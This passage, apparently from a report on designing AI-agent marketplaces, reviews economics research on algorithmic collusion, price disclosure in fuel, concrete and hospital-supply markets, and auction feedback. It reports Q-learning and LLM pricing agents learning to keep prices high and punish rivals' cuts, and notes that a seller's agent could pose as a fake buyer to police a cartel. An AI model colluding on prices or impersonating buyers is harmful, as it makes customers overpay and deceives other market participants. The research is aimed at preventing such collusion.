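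Publishing each firm's sales can help firms collude even when their prices are hidden. *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2004) models firms that keep their prices private but can see one another's quantities, much as the lysine and vitamins cartels did. In the model, firms could not sustain any collusion by punishing all firms equally, but they could by treating firms differently. An operator that keeps carriers' prices secret should therefore not publish a monthly table of each carrier's loads.

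It is less clear whether people behave as these models predict. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had people play a repeated market game with noisy prices and varied how long players had to wait before changing their output. Theory predicts that colluders do best when they can react at some intermediate speed. In the laboratory, the usual advantage of fast reactions disappeared once prices were noisy.

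The effect of a delay therefore depends on what the operator delays. Delaying accurate prices for individual sellers can only hinder collusion, because a seller who undercuts the others has more time before they find out. Combining noisy market prices into a periodic report also gives that seller more time, but it makes the evidence of cheating more reliable and stops sellers from reacting to every fluctuation. If the sellers are patient, the better evidence may help colluders more than the delay hinders them.

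### Q-learning agents with a noisy market price

The theory describes the best that colluders could do, but agents that learn by trial and error might never find such a scheme. In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021), Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, who also ran the earlier Q-learning experiments, tested this in a version of Green and Porter's market. In the basic experiment, two agents repeatedly chose how much to produce. The market price was either 290 or 310, with equal probability, minus the agents' combined output. Each agent based its next decision only on the previous price.

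At the competitive benchmark, each agent produces 100 and earns 10,000 per period. With full collusion, each produces 75 and earns 11,250. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions of each version and let the agents settle, as in their earlier experiments. They also tested versions with constant demand, with agents that could see each other's output, and with larger demand shocks. The table shows what share of the possible gain from collusion the agents obtained.

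| What agents see | Constant demand | Shocks of up to 10 | Shocks of up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each other's output | 84% | 80% | 84% |
| Market price only | 90% | 76% | 72% |

When demand was constant, an agent could infer its rival's output from the price, so hiding that output did not reduce collusion. Collusion was slightly stronger than when agents saw individual data. Calzolari and colleagues suggest that the agents learned better because they had fewer situations to distinguish, or that simpler strategies were easier to coordinate. When two sellers face constant demand, a total or an average can evidently be as useful for colluding as each seller's own figures.

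When agents could see each other's output, the smaller demand shocks reduced collusion slightly and the larger ones did not reduce it at all. After allowing for the effect of the shocks themselves, the researchers estimated that imperfect monitoring reduced the agents' share of the possible gain from collusion by about 9 percentage points in the basic experiment. With the larger shocks, which could raise or lower demand by a sixth of its average, the reduction was 17 to 18 points. Neither reduction is large enough for an operator to rely on noise to prevent collusion. The money at stake is modest, because full collusion raises profits by only 12.5% in this market, and the agents in the basic experiment gained about 9.5%.

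The agents had learned something close to Green and Porter's price wars. In the original model, a price war lasts for a set number of periods, which these agents could not count because they remembered only one period. Instead, both punished a low price by increasing their output, then gradually reduced it, so the price rose a little every period until it returned to the collusive level. When the researchers forced one agent to overproduce, the other punished it less severely if demand was high, because the resulting price could also have come from weak demand and normal output.

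Adding competitors weakened collusion only slowly. Three agents obtained 73% of the possible gain and four obtained 67%. Giving two agents a three-period memory lowered the figure to 65%, probably because they had far more situations to learn about. When demand shocks tended to persist from one period to the next, the figure rose to 87%.

Frequent changes of partner reduced collusion only temporarily. When the researchers matched trained agents with new partners and stopped them from exploring at random, the agents' share of the possible gain from collusion fell from 75% to about 40%, then climbed above 60% within a few thousand periods. The agents needed only 5% to 10% of their original learning time to approach a stable level again. In theory, punishment is less of a threat when participants leave, but a replacement that has already learned to collude elsewhere may soon collude with its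 new partners.

### Agents that reprice at different times

In most of these experiments, all agents change their prices at the same moment, which real sellers rarely do. One seller may reprice when its stock runs low, and another when visits to its website increase. Some already exploit these differences in timing. On its website, one repricing company tells clients to "Schedule your most aggressive moves during their off-hours".

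*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) simulates two Q-learning sellers that update their prices at random times. Whenever one updates, the other updates at the same moment with a fixed probability, which the researchers varied from 0 (independent timing) to 1 (always together). They tested three versions of the sellers. One saw the rival's current price, another saw only the rival's average price since its own last update, and the third had no memory of prices.

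The agents that saw the current price colluded no matter how synchronized their timing was. Even with independent timing, their profits stayed well above the competitive benchmark, and they consistently punished price cuts before returning to high prices. To check for punishment, the researchers forced random price cuts and used a pattern-matching program to compare the agents' reactions with those of untrained agents.

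Agents that saw only an average price needed highly synchronized updates to collude. When they updated independently, hardly any learned to punish price cuts, and their profits were barely above those of agents that priced at random. An average mixes prices from before and after a rival's change, so an agent cannot easily connect a particular cut with its own response. When both agents always update together, each price lasts for exactly one interval, so the average equals the last price and no longer protects against collusion.

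Of the agent experiments, those by Conjeaud and colleagues most directly support averaging a price feed. They recommend that platforms publish statistics aggregated over time instead of competitors' current prices. Their experiments used two sellers and ten runs at each setting, with demand that did not vary between periods. Each agent's averaging period also depended on when it updated, so the two agents averaged over different stretches of time. A public weekly average would give all sellers the same figures at the same moment, and they might all reprice in response. To avoid this, a cautious operator would send each agent its average at a different time.

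Whether agents updated at the same time mattered even for those without memory, which cannot punish a rival. When two such agents both charge low prices, their estimates of what a low price earns gradually fall. If they update together, both may switch to high prices at about the same time, earn more, and stay there for a while. If they update separately, the one that switches first loses sales to the other and learns to avoid high prices. In 100 runs at each setting, the memoryless agents ended close to the competitive benchmark when they updated at independent times.

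The researchers confirmed the explanation by changing the update timing partway through a simulation with two prices. After 100,000 simultaneous updates, the agents were alternating between high and low prices. Once they updated independently, their estimates fell and they charged the low price most of the time.

A marketplace can affect this timing. If sellers send price changes through the platform, as on Amazon, the platform can process each seller's changes at slightly different, random times. By contrast, Western Australia requires petrol stations to change their prices together once a day, which creates the same synchrony that helped agents collude here. Auction platforms have less control over timing because bidders in the same sale must compete at the same time.

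### LLM agents with unequal data

LLM agents can try to interpret incomplete data from the start. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested pairs of patient agents built on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each agent received its own past prices, sales and profits. Both also received their rival's past prices in the equal-data runs, but only one did in the unequal-data runs. The researchers ran each version ten times and stopped a run when the two prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

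The agents settled at an average price of 1.80 with equal data, 22% above the competitive benchmark of 1.47, and at 1.58 with unequal data, 7% above it. In one typical run with unequal data, the agent without the rival's prices started at 1.60 and stayed there, explaining that it lacked data and preferred to be cautious. The other agent raised its price to 1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55 to take some of its rival's customers.

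The result fits the theory that a seller must see its rival's prices to collude with it. But the researchers did not test a market in which neither agent saw the other's prices, which is what an operator would create by closing the feed. An agent with more data than its rival can exploit it, but two uninformed agents would not have that advantage. Both might choose a price of 1.60, which is 9% above the benchmark, and stay there.

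The paper compared several other kinds of pairing and larger groups, all with full access to rivals' prices.

| Agents | Average price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| One large model, one smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| LLM and Q-learning agent that had stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| LLM and Q-learning agent that was still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
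| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% |

The Q-learning pairs and the groups of five never settled on stable prices, so their figures are averages of the lowest price in the last period. Pairing different kinds of agent apparently disrupted collusion at least as much as withholding data from one of them. The LLM agent tried to hold a steady price, but the Q-learning agent kept switching to other prices. A difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price, though the agents took more than twice as long to reach it. The larger model set a steady price early, and the smaller one gradually followed.

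Adding sellers helped less than the last column suggests, because the paper compares every group with the competitive price for two sellers. Under its demand formula, the competitive price falls to about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Compared with these lower prices, four agents priced about 23% above the competitive level and five about 15% above it. Three agents reached 2.00, the monopoly price for three sellers, though they may have settled on it because it is a round number.

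GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, kept prices high even with unequal data. Across five runs of each version, unequal data reduced its average price from 57% above the benchmark to 42% above it. The drop was as large as with DeepSeek-R1 but started from a much higher price. Both GPT-5-mini prices, 2.31 and 2.09, were above the monopoly price of 1.92, so the agents would have earned more by charging less. Two short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents priced too low, at 29% below the benchmark and close to cost. Because the model priced too high in some cases and too low in another, it is hard to tell how much of a high price comes from monitoring a rival.

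The researchers also told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. Two patient agents with equal data then charged 1.04 on average, just above their cost of 1. Hiding one agent's prices from the other raised the average to 1.44.

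## What publishing prices did in real markets

Most of the pricing experiments described so far simulated customers with a formula that responded to every price. Real buyers often don't know what other sellers charge, so a rule that hides prices from competitors can also leave buyers paying too much. Several governments have published prices to help buyers. In one market, prices then rose by about 20%, and in another they fell by 2% to 3%.

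### How one price list can work both ways

*Whom to Inform about Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2023) uses a model by the economist Hal Varian to show how published prices help buyers. Some buyers know all prices and go to the cheapest seller. The others pick a seller at random and buy if the price is no higher than a fixed maximum. Sellers undercut each other to win the informed buyers, but each could instead charge the maximum and sell only to its uninformed customers. In equilibrium, a seller earns no more on average than it would by doing this.

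Suppose two sellers would together earn 100 per period if both charged the maximum price, and a share $s$ of buyers know all prices. If the sellers compete, each earns $50(1-s)$. Publishing prices increases $s$, which lowers profits and prices.

The model leaves out collusion, but it is easy to add. Two colluding sellers charge the maximum and earn 50 each. If one slightly undercuts the other, it keeps its own customers and wins the other's informed ones, so it earns $50(1+s)$ until its rival notices and the two go back to competing.

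| Share of informed buyers | Each seller's profit if they compete | Each seller's profit if they collude | A cheat's profit until its rival notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40% | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| 80% | 10 | 50 | 90 |

A seller that cheats gains $50s$ per period before the rival notices and loses $50s$ per period afterwards. Having more buyers who know the prices increases both amounts equally, so the number of these buyers does not affect whether collusion holds. If the rival notices after $k$ periods, the condition for collusion is still $\delta^k \ge 1/2$, as it was when all buyers knew the prices.

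A public price list should therefore lower prices if sellers keep competing. But if they were competing only because they could not see each other's price cuts, the list might let them start colluding, even if many buyers read it.

### Secret discounts on concrete and stents

Danish concrete producers used to publish list prices and give individual customers confidential discounts, which averaged more than 25%. Denmark's Competition Council thought builders would get better deals if they knew what others paid. In October 1993 it decided to collect invoices from 18 plants in three regions and to publish each plant's list price, average price and average of its five lowest prices for two grades of concrete.

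Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, report that average prices for the two grades rose by 19% between January and October 1994, then levelled off. Consumer prices rose by 1.9% over the first three quarters of that year. The change was sharpest around Aarhus, where four plants with three owners served almost the whole local market. The first figures appeared on 8 April, and between April and July these plants' prices rose by 20% to 25%. Prices initially varied by up to 30% around their average, but by the end they were within 2% to 4% of it, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

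Prices rose much less in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete closely, and in Copenhagen, where the Council published prices for only half the plants. We would expect this if the published prices helped neighbouring producers watch each other.

A building boom is a less likely explanation. Concrete production grew by almost 20% in 1994, but it remained below its 1991 level. In 1987, when production was over 50% higher than in 1994, plants used only about 41% of their capacity. The price of cement, the main raw material, fell. The study's main weakness is that it has no prices from before January 1994 or from regions where the Council published nothing. The Council had some earlier data but refused to share them.

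Even without colluding, producers might have stopped giving large discounts. A producer that knows its lowest prices will appear in a newsletter may refuse a discount to one builder because the others would then ask for it too. The Danish data cannot distinguish this explanation from collusion, but under either explanation, publication raised prices.

The published prices were typically three months old, far too short a delay to discourage collusion among three owners who expected to stay in business. The figures were also more trustworthy than any the producers could easily have compiled themselves. Albaek and colleagues point out that a firm giving secret discounts has a reason to lie about its prices to a trade association. An agent marketplace that records every sale could, like the Council, publish figures that sellers cannot falsify.

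The Council stopped publishing in December 1996. It had hoped that publishing would narrow the gap between list and actual prices, but concluded that the gap had narrowed only because actual prices had risen. According to Albaek and colleagues, two studies of US railways similarly found that freight rates rose after Congress required disclosure of contract terms.

Price data helped some buyers in another market with confidential prices. Grennan and Swanson (2020), in *Transparency and Negotiated Prices*, studied PriceGuide, a service that lets subscribing hospitals compare what they pay for supplies. They used purchase orders from about 17% of US hospitals between 2009 and 2014. Each new member submitted a year of past orders, so the researchers could compare the prices it paid before and after it joined. Hospitals that joined at other times served as a control group.

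Their main example was coronary stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, which cost $1,615 on average. Access to the data had little effect on the average price. But where a hospital had been paying a high price for a brand, the price fell by $27, and by $71 if the hospital also bought a lot of it. The researchers then looked at 52 product types. Among expensive, high-volume purchases, hospitals saved 3.9% on items that doctors choose with little regard to price, such as stents and artificial hips, and 1.6% on commodities such as gloves.

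The savings seem to come from learning how low a price a supplier will accept. Hospitals might also have used the data to check whether their negotiators were trying hard enough, but tests on newly launched brands gave only weak support for this. Long contracts limited the savings because a hospital that discovers it is overpaying may have to wait to renegotiate.

There was a hint of the Danish problem in the items that doctors choose, where prices rose by 1.4% at hospitals that had been paying the lowest prices. Suppliers may have become less willing to give discounts that other hospitals would see. However, the increase disappeared when the researchers changed their statistical method.

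PriceGuide gave its data to buyers, whereas Danish producers could read the same newsletter as their customers. This probably explains much of the difference, though hospitals chose to subscribe and the two industries differ in many other ways. Grennan and Swanson caution that a general policy of publishing prices could have different effects from a subscription service, and they leave the question of collusion among suppliers to future research.

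### Live fuel prices in Chile and Germany

Fuel prices are easier to compare than concrete prices because stations display them on signs. A website that lists fuel prices lets drivers check them without passing each station, but it also lets competing stations do so.

In 2012, Chile required petrol stations to post their prices on a government website and update them within 15 minutes of a change at the pump. The website covered the Santiago region from 1 March and expanded in stages to the rest of the country by July. Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, used these staggered starts to estimate the effect on stations' margins in six large cities. Margins rose by about 9% on average, and the estimate stayed between 8% and 11% when Luco left out any one city. The four large brands all raised their margins by similar amounts.

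The effect on margins varied by area, from a rise of around 12% in the poorest areas to a fall of 4% in the richest. This seems to reflect how many people looked up prices on a smartphone app more than income itself, since margins rose where few people searched and fell where many did. In Luco's model, unlike the simple one above, if enough drivers search, this can outweigh the benefit that stations get from seeing each other's price cuts sooner.

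The evidence on searching is only a correlation, and the app's records don't show whether a user was a driver or a station manager checking on competitors. The regions also joined in only four groups, which limits the number of independent comparisons. Luco estimated that a driver who switched to the cheapest nearby station could save between $8 and $38 a year, while the average station earned an extra $27,000 in 2013.

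Germany introduced a similar scheme in September 2013 with better results. Stations must report every price change in real time to the Federal Cartel Office's Market Transparency Unit, which passes the prices to apps and websites. Montag and colleagues compared German stations with French ones, whose prices had been in a public database since 2007. They found that the German scheme lowered petrol prices by about 2.7% and diesel prices by about 1.8%. The effect weakened after five months and settled at 1% to 2%.

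Montag estimates the price cuts at 4 to 6 cents a litre for petrol and 2 to 4 cents for diesel, which is large when the margin is only about 10 cents. Drivers reported the German prices from before September 2013 through an app, so those prices might not be fully representative. A check using official weekly prices from the other EU countries gave similar results.

The two countries may have differed most in what sellers already knew. The Federal Cartel Office had found that Germany's large oil companies made their stations report local competitors' prices several times a day, so sellers learned little from the feed, while drivers learned a great deal. In Denmark, the discounts had been secret, so sellers learned much more from publication.

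Within a year, 44 websites and apps were using the feed to show German drivers the prices, and prices fell further where local radio stations began to read out the cheapest ones. The published version of the study, *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (2026), concludes that disclosure works best when few buyers knew the prices beforehand, when there are many sellers, and when information campaigns accompany it. The first condition may explain why petrol prices fell more than diesel prices. Diesel drivers cover about twice the distance that petrol drivers do and used the apps more, but more of them had probably been comparing prices before disclosure began.

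Buyers in some other markets hardly had to search for prices. Luco cites a study of Italian motorways, where signs showing the prices of nearby fuel stations reduced margins by 20%. In Israel, supermarket prices fell some months after the government required chains to publish them online. According to Montag and colleagues, cheap chains used the published comparisons to make their advertising more credible.

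*New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets* (Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter, 2025) supports the finding for Germany but reports no notable effect from similar rules in France. Speakers at a British trade event disagreed about Germany, saying the feed had not meaningfully changed average prices (Forecourt Trader, *German Fuel Finder leads to “no clear reduction” in fuel costs*). The two views of Germany may be compatible, because an effect of 1% or 2% is easy to miss when oil prices move much more.

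The German fuel market has also changed since 2013. Early on, prices typically went through one cycle of increases and cuts a day. By early 2026 there were seven or eight cycles, and stations changed their prices more than 20 times a day. Conjeaud and colleagues cite research showing that pricing algorithms have increased margins in this market. The price feed helped drivers when it was new, but it may now be more useful to stations that set prices with software.

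An allegation against Amazon suggests how a seller's software could use public prices. *新江湖演义* (观潮Guanchao, 2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, summarises the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint about Amazon's "Project Nessie". The complaint alleges that Project Nessie predicted whether other retailers would follow a price increase and used the predictions to decide when to raise Amazon's prices. It puts the extra profit at more than $1 billion. No court had ruled on the allegation when the essay appeared.

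One alternative is to publish only the cheapest offers, so that sellers compete for a place on the list. Martin (2020), in *Market Transparency and Consumer Search*, estimated that German drivers would do best if they saw only the cheapest 20% of prices, which would reduce their spending by 1.2%. Austria publishes prices only for the cheaper half of its petrol stations. Bernhardt and colleagues found that a 2011 Austrian law on the timing of price changes initially lowered petrol prices, but that later transparency measures reversed the effect. A list of the cheapest offers could still help colluding sellers notice when one of them undercuts the others, because that seller is likely to appear on it.

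Taking the data away from only one seller can also weaken price competition. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied a fuel market in which one firm lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices after an antitrust settlement. Price competition weakened, apparently because not having the data committed the firm to its own prices.

### Prices that change together

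Fuel rules differ in when stations may change their prices as well as in what they publish. Under Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme, which began in 2001, stations must tell the government their next day's prices, and they all change prices at the same time each day. Conjeaud and colleagues describe a long argument between Australia's competition authority and academics about the scheme's effect, but say that most research points to higher prices and tacit collusion.

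*Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) found that stations raised prices gradually over three years. The dominant firms led the increases and experimented with different pricing patterns until their competitors had an obvious one to follow. In Luco's summary of an earlier version of the research, the stations took twelve years to learn to use the scheme this way. An evaluation one or two years after the scheme began would have missed this coordination.

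FuelWatch lets a firm that leads a price increase test clearly whether the others will follow. The firm may lose a day's sales, but its competitors all see the new price before they choose their next one. Some types of AI agent might need less time to coordinate increases than the Australian firms did. At one price a day, the Q-learning agents of Calvano and colleagues would need over 2,300 years to settle on a strategy, so an owner would have to train them in a simulation first. LLM agents could try to lead an increase on their first day.

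Germany adopted a rule closer to FuelWatch's timing on 1 April 2026, after the war in Iran had driven up fuel prices. Stations may now raise prices only once a day, at noon, but can still cut them at any time. The government wanted to make prices more transparent and prevent short price spikes.

*Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change. After allowing for taxes and wholesale prices, it found that petrol margins had risen by 5 to 6 cents a litre, about as much as petrol drivers had gained from the price feed in 2013. The estimated increase for diesel was 2 to 3 cents, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

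The comparison covers only a few weeks of an energy crisis and has no control group, since the rule applied to every station in the country at once. The effect was strongest immediately after the change and then weakened. Higher margins need not mean collusion. A station that cuts its price in the afternoon cannot raise it again until noon the next day, which might discourage it from cutting even if it ignores what its competitors do.

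Later assessments agree that the rule made prices more predictable but disagree on whether it made them steadier. In June, the motoring association ADAC reported record price swings within the day, according to dpa's *Germany sees record swings in fuel prices under new rules* (2026). In July, the Federal Cartel Office's *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026) reported far fewer fluctuations. Both findings can be true if prices change less often but jump further at noon. A government evaluation described in Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* counted only six or seven price changes and found that fuel had probably not become cheaper.

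By September, opposition to the rule was growing. dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) reported an initiative from the state of Schleswig-Holstein, after which the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, considered abolishing the rule. ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) noted that drivers now knew the best time of day to fill up, but the hoped-for fall in prices had not come.

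An agent marketplace can publish prices without copying this timing. Drivers gained from Germany's price feed, which originally let stations change their prices at any time. The comparison with Western Australia is loose, but it is consistent with the simulations in which Q-learning agents colluded more when they updated at the same time.

### When buyers' agents ask for quotes

A buyer with an AI agent may not need a public price list. In the freight marketplace, a shipper's agent could ask 30 carriers for a price on the same load within seconds, and only the shipper would see the answers. In the two-seller model, this increases the share of informed buyers without shortening the time a seller takes to notice a price cut. Buyers get the main benefit of published prices, while sellers still have to infer one another's prices from lost business.

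This works only if the agents compare offers. Microsoft tested this in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where consumers' agents search for businesses and negotiate with the businesses' agents. The consumers' agents tended to accept the first proposal they received. 观潮Guanchao reports that a fast response could be worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as better service. An agent that takes the first acceptable offer behaves much like an uninformed buyer in Varian's model, and sellers have little reason to lower their prices for it.

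An operator could reduce this bias by collecting quotes until a deadline and then delivering them all at once, in random order, so sellers would gain nothing by answering first. This would turn each request into a sealed reverse auction, but the buyer's agent could still weigh reliability or delivery times against the price.

Buyers' agents also differ in how well they negotiate. In December 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment called Project Deal, in which it gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each and a Claude agent to buy and sell their belongings for them. The agents chose what to list, haggled and closed deals, and the employees then exchanged the real items. The company ran four versions of the market. In two, everyone had Anthropic's strongest model, and in the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting a weaker one without being told.

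In the mixed markets, people with the stronger model completed about two more deals on average, and that model sold the same items for $3.64 more. One folding bicycle sold for $38 with the weaker model as the seller's agent and $65 with the stronger one, though the buyer and seller were the same. Telling an agent to bargain hard or be friendly made almost no difference. Participants hardly noticed that some of them had worse agents.

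This was a small, friendly market within one company, so the size of the gap may not carry over to freight or hospital supplies. But the result suggests that buyers with weaker agents could keep overpaying without realising it, even if every seller answers their requests. Figures on what other buyers paid, if kept hidden from sellers, could help these buyers discover that they are paying too much, as PriceGuide did for the hospitals.

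That last condition is hard to enforce, because a seller's agent can pose as a buyer. Suppose a carrier secretly undercuts the agreed price on one load in 20. A rival that requests quotes for 50 invented loads has a 92% chance ($1-0.95^{50}$) of seeing at least one cut. Before agents, this took 50 phone calls. If requests are free, an agent can repeat the check every hour, and private quotes become almost as revealing as a public feed.

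The operator could make fake requests expensive without burdening real buyers. It could charge a deposit for each load, regardless of how many quotes the shipper receives, and refund it when the shipper books a carrier. A rival posting 50 invented loads would lose 50 deposits. The operator could also verify that each account belongs to a business that ships goods, and look for accounts that often ask for quotes but rarely buy. A carrier could still get around these checks by asking a friendly shipper to pass on the quotes it receives.

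Sellers might respond by quoting the agreed price to strangers and offering discounts only to customers they know. Fake buyers and genuine new customers would then both learn little. The new customers would be comparing 30 quotes that all left out the discount, like Danish builders who could see only the list price.

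## Feedback to learning bidders after each auction

A carrier that loses an auction for a load knows that its offer was too high, but not whether $10 less or $200 less would have won. If the marketplace disclosed the price it had to beat, agents that learn by trial and error could work out how their other possible bids would have done, and in some experiments this makes them compete harder. The usual argument against disclosure is that members of a bidding ring could use that price to check one another's bids.

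### Learning from one bid or from all of them

Suppose a Q-learning agent values an item at 1 and bids 0.40 in a first-price auction against a rival that bids 0.30. It wins and earns 0.60. If the marketplace reports only this result, the agent can update only its estimate of what a bid of 0.40 earns. Researchers call this asynchronous updating.

The marketplace could also report the minimum bid to win, the lowest bid that would have won the agent the auction. The agent can then calculate what each alternative bid would have earned.

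| Bid | Profit against a rival's bid of 0.30 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 on average (a tie) |
| 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 |

With every-bid updating (synchronous updating in the literature), the agent corrects its whole table after each auction. For every possible bid $b$,

$$Q_{t+1}(b) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(b) + \alpha\left[R_t(b) + \delta \max_{b'} Q_t(b')\right],$$

where $R_t(b)$ is the profit that $b$ would have earned against the rivals' actual bids. As before, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ the discount factor.

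Own-bid updating requires only the agent's own bid and profit. In a first-price auction, every-bid updating also requires the highest rival bid, but not bidders' names or the other losing bids. Losers therefore learn the winning bid, and the winner learns the highest losing bid. If there are only two bidders, each learns the other's bid.

Other markets require more data. To calculate what it would have earned at a different price, a shop needs its rivals' prices and an estimate of how customers respond to them. An advertiser in an auction for several slots needs all of its rivals' bids.

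### Why feedback raised first-price bids

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz found that Q-learning bidders collude in first-price but not second-price auctions. They used a deliberately simple market and ran 1,000 experiments of 1,000,000 auctions each. Two agents valued every item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each agent kept one estimate for each of these 19 bids and had no other memory of earlier auctions. After each auction, it learned only its own result.

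In the second-price auctions, both agents ended up bidding 0.95, the competitive benchmark. In the first-price auctions, bids varied widely between experiments and averaged 0.24, so the seller lost about three quarters of its revenue.

Without memory, the agents cannot tacitly collude in the strict sense. Their low bids come from outdated estimates of each bid's value. Banchio and Skrzypacz illustrate this with two agents, A and B, that have both been bidding 0.3. Each wins half the auctions and earns 0.35 on average, or 35 in total at their discount factor of 0.99. A then tries 0.4, wins every auction and earns 0.6 each time. B keeps losing, so its estimate for 0.3 falls until it tries other bids and eventually settles on 0.4 too.

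Each agent now wins half the auctions again but earns only 0.3 per auction on average, worth 30 in total. A's estimate for a bid of 0.3 is still about 35, because A has not used that bid since it was profitable. When A's estimate for 0.4 drops below that, A goes back to 0.3. B's estimate for 0.3 stopped falling when B switched to other bids, so B may soon return to it too. The agents move up and down among low bids and never stay at high ones.

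If the marketplace reveals the minimum bid to win, both agents can see that 0.3 would have lost while they were bidding 0.4. Their estimates for 0.3 fall after every auction, and neither has a reason to return to it. They can also see that 0.45 would have won outright and earned 0.55. Each agent calculates as if the other's bid were fixed, so it doesn't consider that both could lower their bids together. In 500 simulations with this feedback, bids climbed to around 0.9. They stopped there because the bid grid was coarse. Two agents bidding 0.9 earn 0.05 each on average, and one that raised its bid to 0.95 would earn the same.

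Second-price bidders did not need the feedback to bid competitively. If an agent's rival bids 0.3 in a second-price auction, the agent pays 0.3 whether it wins with a bid of 0.4 or one just above 0.3, so it has no reason to lower its bid. In a first-price auction, it learns to win by as little as possible, which pulls both bids down. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations for the difference between the formats, for example by letting agents experiment only with neighbouring bids and by starting them at low bids. Neither change removed the difference. However, second-price bids also fell below the competitive level when the researchers artificially pushed the agents towards low bids.

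Google introduced this kind of feedback in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price. It promised buyers "the minimum bid price to win after the auction closes". Banchio and Skrzypacz see this as support for their result, but Google may have had an ordinary commercial reason to share the price, since bidders that had just started paying their own bids would have wanted to know how much they were overpaying.

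Banchio and Skrzypacz also warn that bidders might switch to software that remembers what their rival bid in the last auction, and could then use the same feedback to collude. Their agents could not remember this.

### Search advertising, where hiding bids raised revenue

In *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues studied agents with that kind of memory and reached the opposite conclusion about disclosure. They simulated the auctions that search engines use to sell advertising slots. Higher bidders get better slots, and each winner pays, per click, the bid of the advertiser ranked just below it. In the paper's example, two slots attract five and two clicks, and three advertisers value a click at 3, 2 and 1. In the competitive benchmark, the second advertiser bids 1.6 and the third bids 1, so the platform earns 5 × 1.6 + 2 × 1 = 10.

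The researchers compared two disclosure rules. Under one, all agents saw the bids from the previous round, remembered them and used every-bid updating. Under the other, they saw only their own rewards, had no memory and used own-bid updating. Hiding the bids raised the platform's average revenue from 7.20 to 8.76 (22%), with 50 runs under each rule.

This comparison changes the learning rule and the memory together, so Decarolis and colleagues ran further versions to separate them.

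| What the agents saw | How they used it | Revenue (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All rivals' bids | Remembered them, updated every bid | 7.20 (7.03–7.37) |
| All rivals' bids | Remembered them, updated every bid, ignored future profit | 8.57 (8.24–8.90) |
| All rivals' bids | Updated every bid, remembered nothing | 8.65 (8.31–8.99) |
| Own reward only | Updated own bid, remembered nothing | 8.76 (8.39–9.13) |
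| Own reward and price paid | Updated own bid, remembered the last price paid | 7.87 (7.35–8.39) |

The lower revenue depended on both memory and concern for the future. Without memory, agents that saw all the bids produced almost as much revenue as agents that saw none. The last row shows that hiding rivals' bids may not be enough. An advertiser pays the bid of the one below it, so an agent that remembers past prices learns something about a rival even when the platform publishes no bids.

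Most of the difference came from the middle advertiser, whose bid determines what the top one pays. It bid 1.2 on average when the platform showed the bids and 1.51 when it hid them. The lowest advertiser never won a slot. Any bid below the middle advertiser's earned it nothing, and it kept switching between bids from 0.2 to 1. When the researchers forced the middle advertiser up from 1.2 to 1.6, the lowest one also bid more, which raised the price the middle one paid. Bids returned to their earlier pattern within two to five rounds. The lowest advertiser's higher bid works much like a punishment, and it costs that advertiser nothing because it earns nothing anyway.

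Banchio and Skrzypacz's two equal bidders could not have behaved like this, because neither was permanently shut out. But none of the versions in the table used equal bidders, so it is unclear how much of the 22% depends on differences between bidders.

The auction format explains why feedback did not help the platform. Agents without memory bid about the same whether or not they saw their rivals' bids. Winners in this auction, as in a second-price auction, do not pay their own bids, so the drift towards low bids that feedback corrects in first-price auctions is probably weak. The gap between revenue of 8.76 and the benchmark of 10 is mostly due to the lowest advertiser's aimless bidding. When the researchers made agents choose the highest of several equally good bids, revenue rose to 10 with hidden bids and was 8 with visible bids.

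The size of the effect depends on the auction. Hiding bids raised revenue by 82% with slots that attracted 100, 3 and 1 clicks, and by 38% under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which each winner pays for the loss it causes other bidders. A platform may therefore hide bids simply to earn more. *Algorithmic Competition and Informational Advantage in Digital Markets* (Decarolis, Pellegrinetti and colleagues, 2025) finds that platforms can also profit from knowing more than advertisers do.

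### Sellers with and without memory

Experiments with sellers separate the effects of memory and learning more clearly. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) simulated two sellers of the same product, each with a cost of 2. Customers bought from the cheaper seller at any price up to 10. The agents had no memory and cared only about current profit. When they updated their estimates only for the price they had just charged, they still settled at a median price of 8.34 across 100 simulations. When they updated their estimates for every price, all the simulations reached 2.13 after about 105 periods, which is a competitive price given the prices the agents could choose from.

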